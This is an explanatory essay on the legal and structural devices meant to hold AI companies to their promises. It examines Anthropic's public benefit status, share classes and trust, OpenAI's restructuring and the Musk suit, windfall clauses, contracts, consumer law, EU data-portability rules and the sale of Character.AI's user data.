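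The law is much less demanding about how directors strike the balance. Variant's *AI Governance*, an article by a venture capital fund, explains that courts check whether directors considered the public benefit, not whether they gave it the right weight. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a Claude subscriber who owns no shares can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. At the $88.91 closing price in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), $2 million is about 22,500 Anthropic shares. A court can order the directors to change course but can't award damages.

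According to Variant, no court has held a company to its stated public benefit in the about fifteen years since the first law creating public benefit corporations. Companies can also drop this status, usually by a simple majority of shareholders' votes. Elon Musk's xAI adopted it in 2023 and abandoned it by May 2024. A study of the nineteen public benefit corporations trading on American markets found that only four required a larger majority to weaken their mission.

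The legal form therefore allows directors to keep an expensive promise but gives them little reason to. That permission still helps directors who want to refuse a takeover bid, which Twitter's directors could not do.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic has added more unusual protections. It has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes in detail:

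| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

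Voting shareholders elect the other three directors, so the founders control those seats and the trust controls the majority. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither has an ordinary vote. The founders' share expires once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

This answers part of the sceptics' argument, because outside shareholders can't vote out a board that refuses to raise prices. But they can refuse to buy more shares, and a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in future bills may need to sell them more. The founders also have a financial interest in profit. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $21 billion at that closing price, and would have more than $4 billion left after giving away the 80% they have pledged.

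The trustees are supposed to have no such stake, and Anthropic says they hold no equity and don't share in its profits. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and they choose their own successors. But the trust can act only through the directors it picks. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, and Variant finds no sign that it can block the release of a model.

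The trust hasn't always had a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), points out that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive could break most ties, so the trust's directors would usually have lost a vote that split along those lines.

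A supermajority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The designers called this a failsafe and planned for the required majority to grow over time. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October. Mowshowitz reads the later filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees support them. If he is right, the trust can check management only when the founders and staff disagree with each other or accept its limits.

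Nobody outside Anthropic has yet seen the trust oppose the founders over something expensive. Its purpose also has little to do with many of the promises that matter to users. For example, its mission to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit doesn't mention prices, so it gives a trustee little basis for objecting to a higher subscription price. The trust is more relevant to safety and to whether people who never use Claude share in the gains.

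### Guardians who used their power

Two companies have tried a similar arrangement, and it went badly at both. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians" because they can override investors and are accountable to no one.

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission. Disputes stayed private until 2021, when the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. The decision harmed investors, as several American states sold their Unilever securities and Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value. It also led Unilever to give the distributor a permanent right in 2022 to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls,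 which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may do too much as well as too little. Variant concludes instead that the board's powers lasted well until 2025, when the brand's new parent removed the independent directors. A veto is therefore not secure if a company's owner can remove the person who holds it.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, under the nonprofit's control. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. Their legal right to fire him was of little use because the staff could leave and take most of the company's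 value with them.

These are only two cases, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that every guardian will fail. Fried thinks Anthropic's failsafe makes its trust more workable, since trustees who can lose their power will avoid provoking a fight. But the failsafe also makes the trust a weaker guarantee to everyone else.

### OpenAI's restructuring and the lawsuit over it

State officials had more success than OpenAI's own directors in holding the company to its promises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they had a say in what happened to the nonprofit's assets. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with both offices. Under the restructuring completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new public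 benefit corporation, and a Foundation committee can veto decisions about safety.

Fried doubts that this will restrain the company much in the near term, because nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. He told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its terms made a share sale difficult. Still, the attorneys general held OpenAI to something it had planned to abandon, which no shareholder has done under public benefit law.

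Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, tried to undo the change in court. He wanted Altman removed and the for-profit business dismantled. He also sought up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the nonprofit, Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

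The jury applied a three-year time limit and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken a promise (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). But the time limit is a real obstacle for anyone in his position. OpenAI changed in stages over six years, and someone who waits until a gradual change is unmistakable may miss the deadline.

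### Giving away a windfall in advance

Some promises of shared benefit concern profits that don't exist yet. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a *windfall clause*, under which an AI company would bind itself in advance to give away part of any extremely large profit. The share would rise with the company's profit, measured against the output of the whole world economy. Here is one of their illustrative schedules, applied to a company that makes $2 trillion in a year when world output is $100 trillion:

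| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share given away | Amount given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | – |

A company that earned $2 trillion in a year would give away $209 billion and keep nearly $1.8 trillion. Signing the commitment is cheap today because such profits are unlikely. If the chance of earning that much in a given year is 1%, the expected cost for that year is about $2 billion. Once the profits were certain, the cost would be a hundred times as high, and few boards would sign.

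The clause could be a contract with a charity, which could then sue for the money. But a company that rich might move profits into affiliates that never signed, or spend money on expansion before it counted as profit. The company could also ask to renegotiate and offer a great deal in return.

OpenAI has already abandoned a promise of this type. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received its 26% stake, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The nonprofit may well end up with more money than it would have under the caps if OpenAI does fairly well, but with much less if OpenAI does spectacularly well, which is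 the outcome the caps were meant for. OpenAI dropped the promise before any investor had reached the limit, because it wanted more capital and investors wanted ordinary shares.

Anthropic has already set shares aside rather than pledging future profits. Its Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, worth roughly $75 billion at the 20 November price. This is more convincing than a pledge because Anthropic would have to take the shares back to break its word. But the percentage doesn't rise as profits grow. If Anthropic made $2 trillion a year in profit, 5% would be $100 billion, less than half what the windfall clause would require.

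### Contracts and copies

A contract is the most direct protection for a firm that uses AI, because the firm can enforce it itself. But the firm needs to be careful about which terms the contract fixes. Suppose it secures a price of $10 per million tokens for two years, and the supplier then retires the model. If the replacement uses twice as many tokens for each task, the firm's bill doubles at the same price per token. A better contract would also specify how long the model will remain available and how much notice the supplier must give before retiring it.

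A supplier that can't raise its prices will want more money at the start or a commitment from the customer in return. But Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to resist long contracts, because they increase lock-in. Unequal notice periods would avoid some of this lock-in, though probably only large customers could get them. For example, the customer could leave with 30 days' notice, while the supplier would have to give a year's notice of worse terms.

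Individual users have to accept standard terms, which usually let the company change the service. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying users after many of them complained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would give "plenty of notice" if it retired the model. In January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o. Because Altman hadn't said how many days' notice users would get, nobody could show that he had broken his promise.

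Users can depend less on some promises by keeping copies of their records. A firm that exports its agent's records every month loses at most a month's worth if the supplier later makes exporting harder. Another company's software must be able to read the export, which is worth testing before the firm wants to leave.

Releasing a model's weights goes further, because the company gives up the power to take the model away. ChatGPT stops working if OpenAI turns off the computers that run it, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has all the numbers needed to run it on their own machines. The developer can remove the files from its website or change the licence for later versions, but it can't erase the copies people have already downloaded, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

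A firm that has its own copy of an AI model can keep using it as long as the firm has suitable computers, but the developer can withhold later versions, as Meta did.

### Can a regulator enforce a promise?

Consumer law can punish companies for misleading customers, even without a negotiated contract. The most concrete AI case so far is about a price rise. In October 2024, Microsoft began adding its Copilot assistant to Australian subscriptions to Microsoft 365, its package of office software. *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges* (Neilson, 2025) reports that the annual price of a personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of a family plan from A$139 to A$179.

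The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft didn't tell them about a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, which they saw only after they had started to cancel. The regulator's chair, quoted by Verdict, said few people would cancel lightly because the software has "limited substitutes". Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to customers who moved to the cheaper plan.

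If all 2.7 million customers had paid the increase, Microsoft would have collected an extra A$108–135 million a year. The court can impose up to A$50 million for each breach, or 30% of adjusted turnover if the benefit can't be calculated (RTTNews, *Australia sues Microsoft over misleading AI-linked price hikes for 365 subscriptions*). Three fines of A$50 million would exceed a year's gain, so the penalty could be a deterrent, unlike the WhatsApp fine. But protection depends on where a customer lives. New Zealand's regulator declined to investigate a complaint about the same practice (Gelling, 2025, *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*).

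Microsoft could have charged just as much if it had clearly announced the increase and the alternative, so the case also doesn't depend on whether it was entitled to raise its prices.

In the United States, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing by either company. If the FTC did find deception, it would usually obtain an order for a first offence, and the company would face large fines only if it broke that order, as Facebook did.

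Deception law works best on statements that people can check. "We don't sell your data" is true or false, whereas a court would probably treat "we want to benefit everyone" as a hope. This gives companies a reason to be vague. OpenAI's advertising principles expose it to more legal risk than its mission does, and a regulator that punished every minor breach might persuade OpenAI's competitors to publish no principles.

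### The right to leave

Competition law seldom forces a company to keep its promises. It can protect alternatives that users can switch to, which makes the promises matter less, but it works slowly. The American cases against Google and Meta began in 2020 and are still under appeal. Competition law can even make promises harder to keep, since rivals who agree to keep an expensive one together may be breaking the law.

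The EU's Digital Markets Act sets duties in advance for companies it calls gatekeepers, which control large services that many businesses need to reach customers. Gatekeepers must let users move their data elsewhere for free, with continuous and real-time access. This includes data generated by users' activity as well as data they typed in. For an AI assistant, that could include years of conversations, and users could keep a rival assistant up to date while deciding whether to switch. Europe's general privacy law also lets people take their data from any company, but that right is narrower and companies have at least a month to respond.

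The EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't automatically cover chatbots. The European Commission has to decide that a particular chatbot fits the Act's list of services, which includes search engines, messaging apps and virtual assistants, and that its owner is a gatekeeper. The usual thresholds for gatekeepers include 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a small company could make it difficult for users to leave without breaking this law.

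The Act also requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other apps on request, which is meant to weaken WhatsApp's network effect. When Meta introduced the feature in Europe in late 2025, the first apps to connect were BirdyChat and Haiket, which hardly anyone used. The right to connect doesn't help people much if their friends have no reason to use it. Data portability may work better for AI, because a chatbot's user can switch to another without persuading anyone else to switch.

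These duties also have drawbacks. A thief might use any route that lets users export their private conversations, so companies have to check who is asking. Apple delayed some of its AI features in the EU in 2024, saying that the Act's interoperability rules could compromise users' security. European users had to wait, whether Apple's motive was security or, as critics suspected, putting pressure on regulators.

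### What happened to Character.AI's chats?

Some promises still matter after the company that made them fails, and users then have to rely on a buyer to keep them. Character.AI let people talk to invented companions, so its records contain unusually intimate conversations. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

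A bankrupt company has to raise what it can for its creditors, and its users' data may be one of the few things left to sell. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company says the service will continue and users' data will transfer with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

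The attorneys general may have influenced that exception, although the company could have had its own reasons for it. Adults' conversations will belong to an owner those users didn't choose. American bankruptcy law offers some protection if a company's privacy policy forbids selling personal data, since the court must then examine the sale more closely and may hear from an independent ombudsman. Many companies avoid this scrutiny by reserving the right in their policies to transfer data if the business changes owners.

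Users can do better if somebody intervenes early. The online toy shop Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information, but it offered its customer list for sale when it failed in 2000. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. An AI company that deleted chats on a schedule couldn't sell them in bankruptcy, so nobody would have to intervene, but users would lose the long memory that makes a companion or assistant useful.

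### Is competition a better discipline?

Companies often reply that the risk of losing customers who feel cheated gives them a stronger reason to behave well than any of these devices could. This argument has considerable merit. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days after users complained, while Australia's case against Microsoft took a year just to reach court. Users can also object to practices that nobody thought to prohibit. A rule written for today's chatbots may protect nobody in three years, or may make it harder for a new company to offer something better.

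Trusts and public benefit status can also hurt the companies they are meant to improve. Fried told Gioino that getting approval from a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public benefit status. A company that raises less money may have to charge its customers more.

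But reputation protects people only against conduct they can see. Users would notice a doubled subscription price at once, but they might never notice that a chatbot had begun to favour advertisers, or that its owner had kept their conversations longer than it said it would. Reputation also matters less to a company that is about to close or be sold, because it has few future customers to lose.

Competition can even undermine a promise meant to benefit people who aren't customers. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society little good, because rivals without them would take any profitable opportunity that those companies' missions ruled out. A windfall clause could have the same problem if only one company signed it. In such cases, a rule that applied to every company would cost each one less than keeping a promise alone.

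Reputation often needs legal backing too. Microsoft's Australian customers could hardly switch to its cheaper plan, or punish the company for hiding it, before they knew the plan existed.
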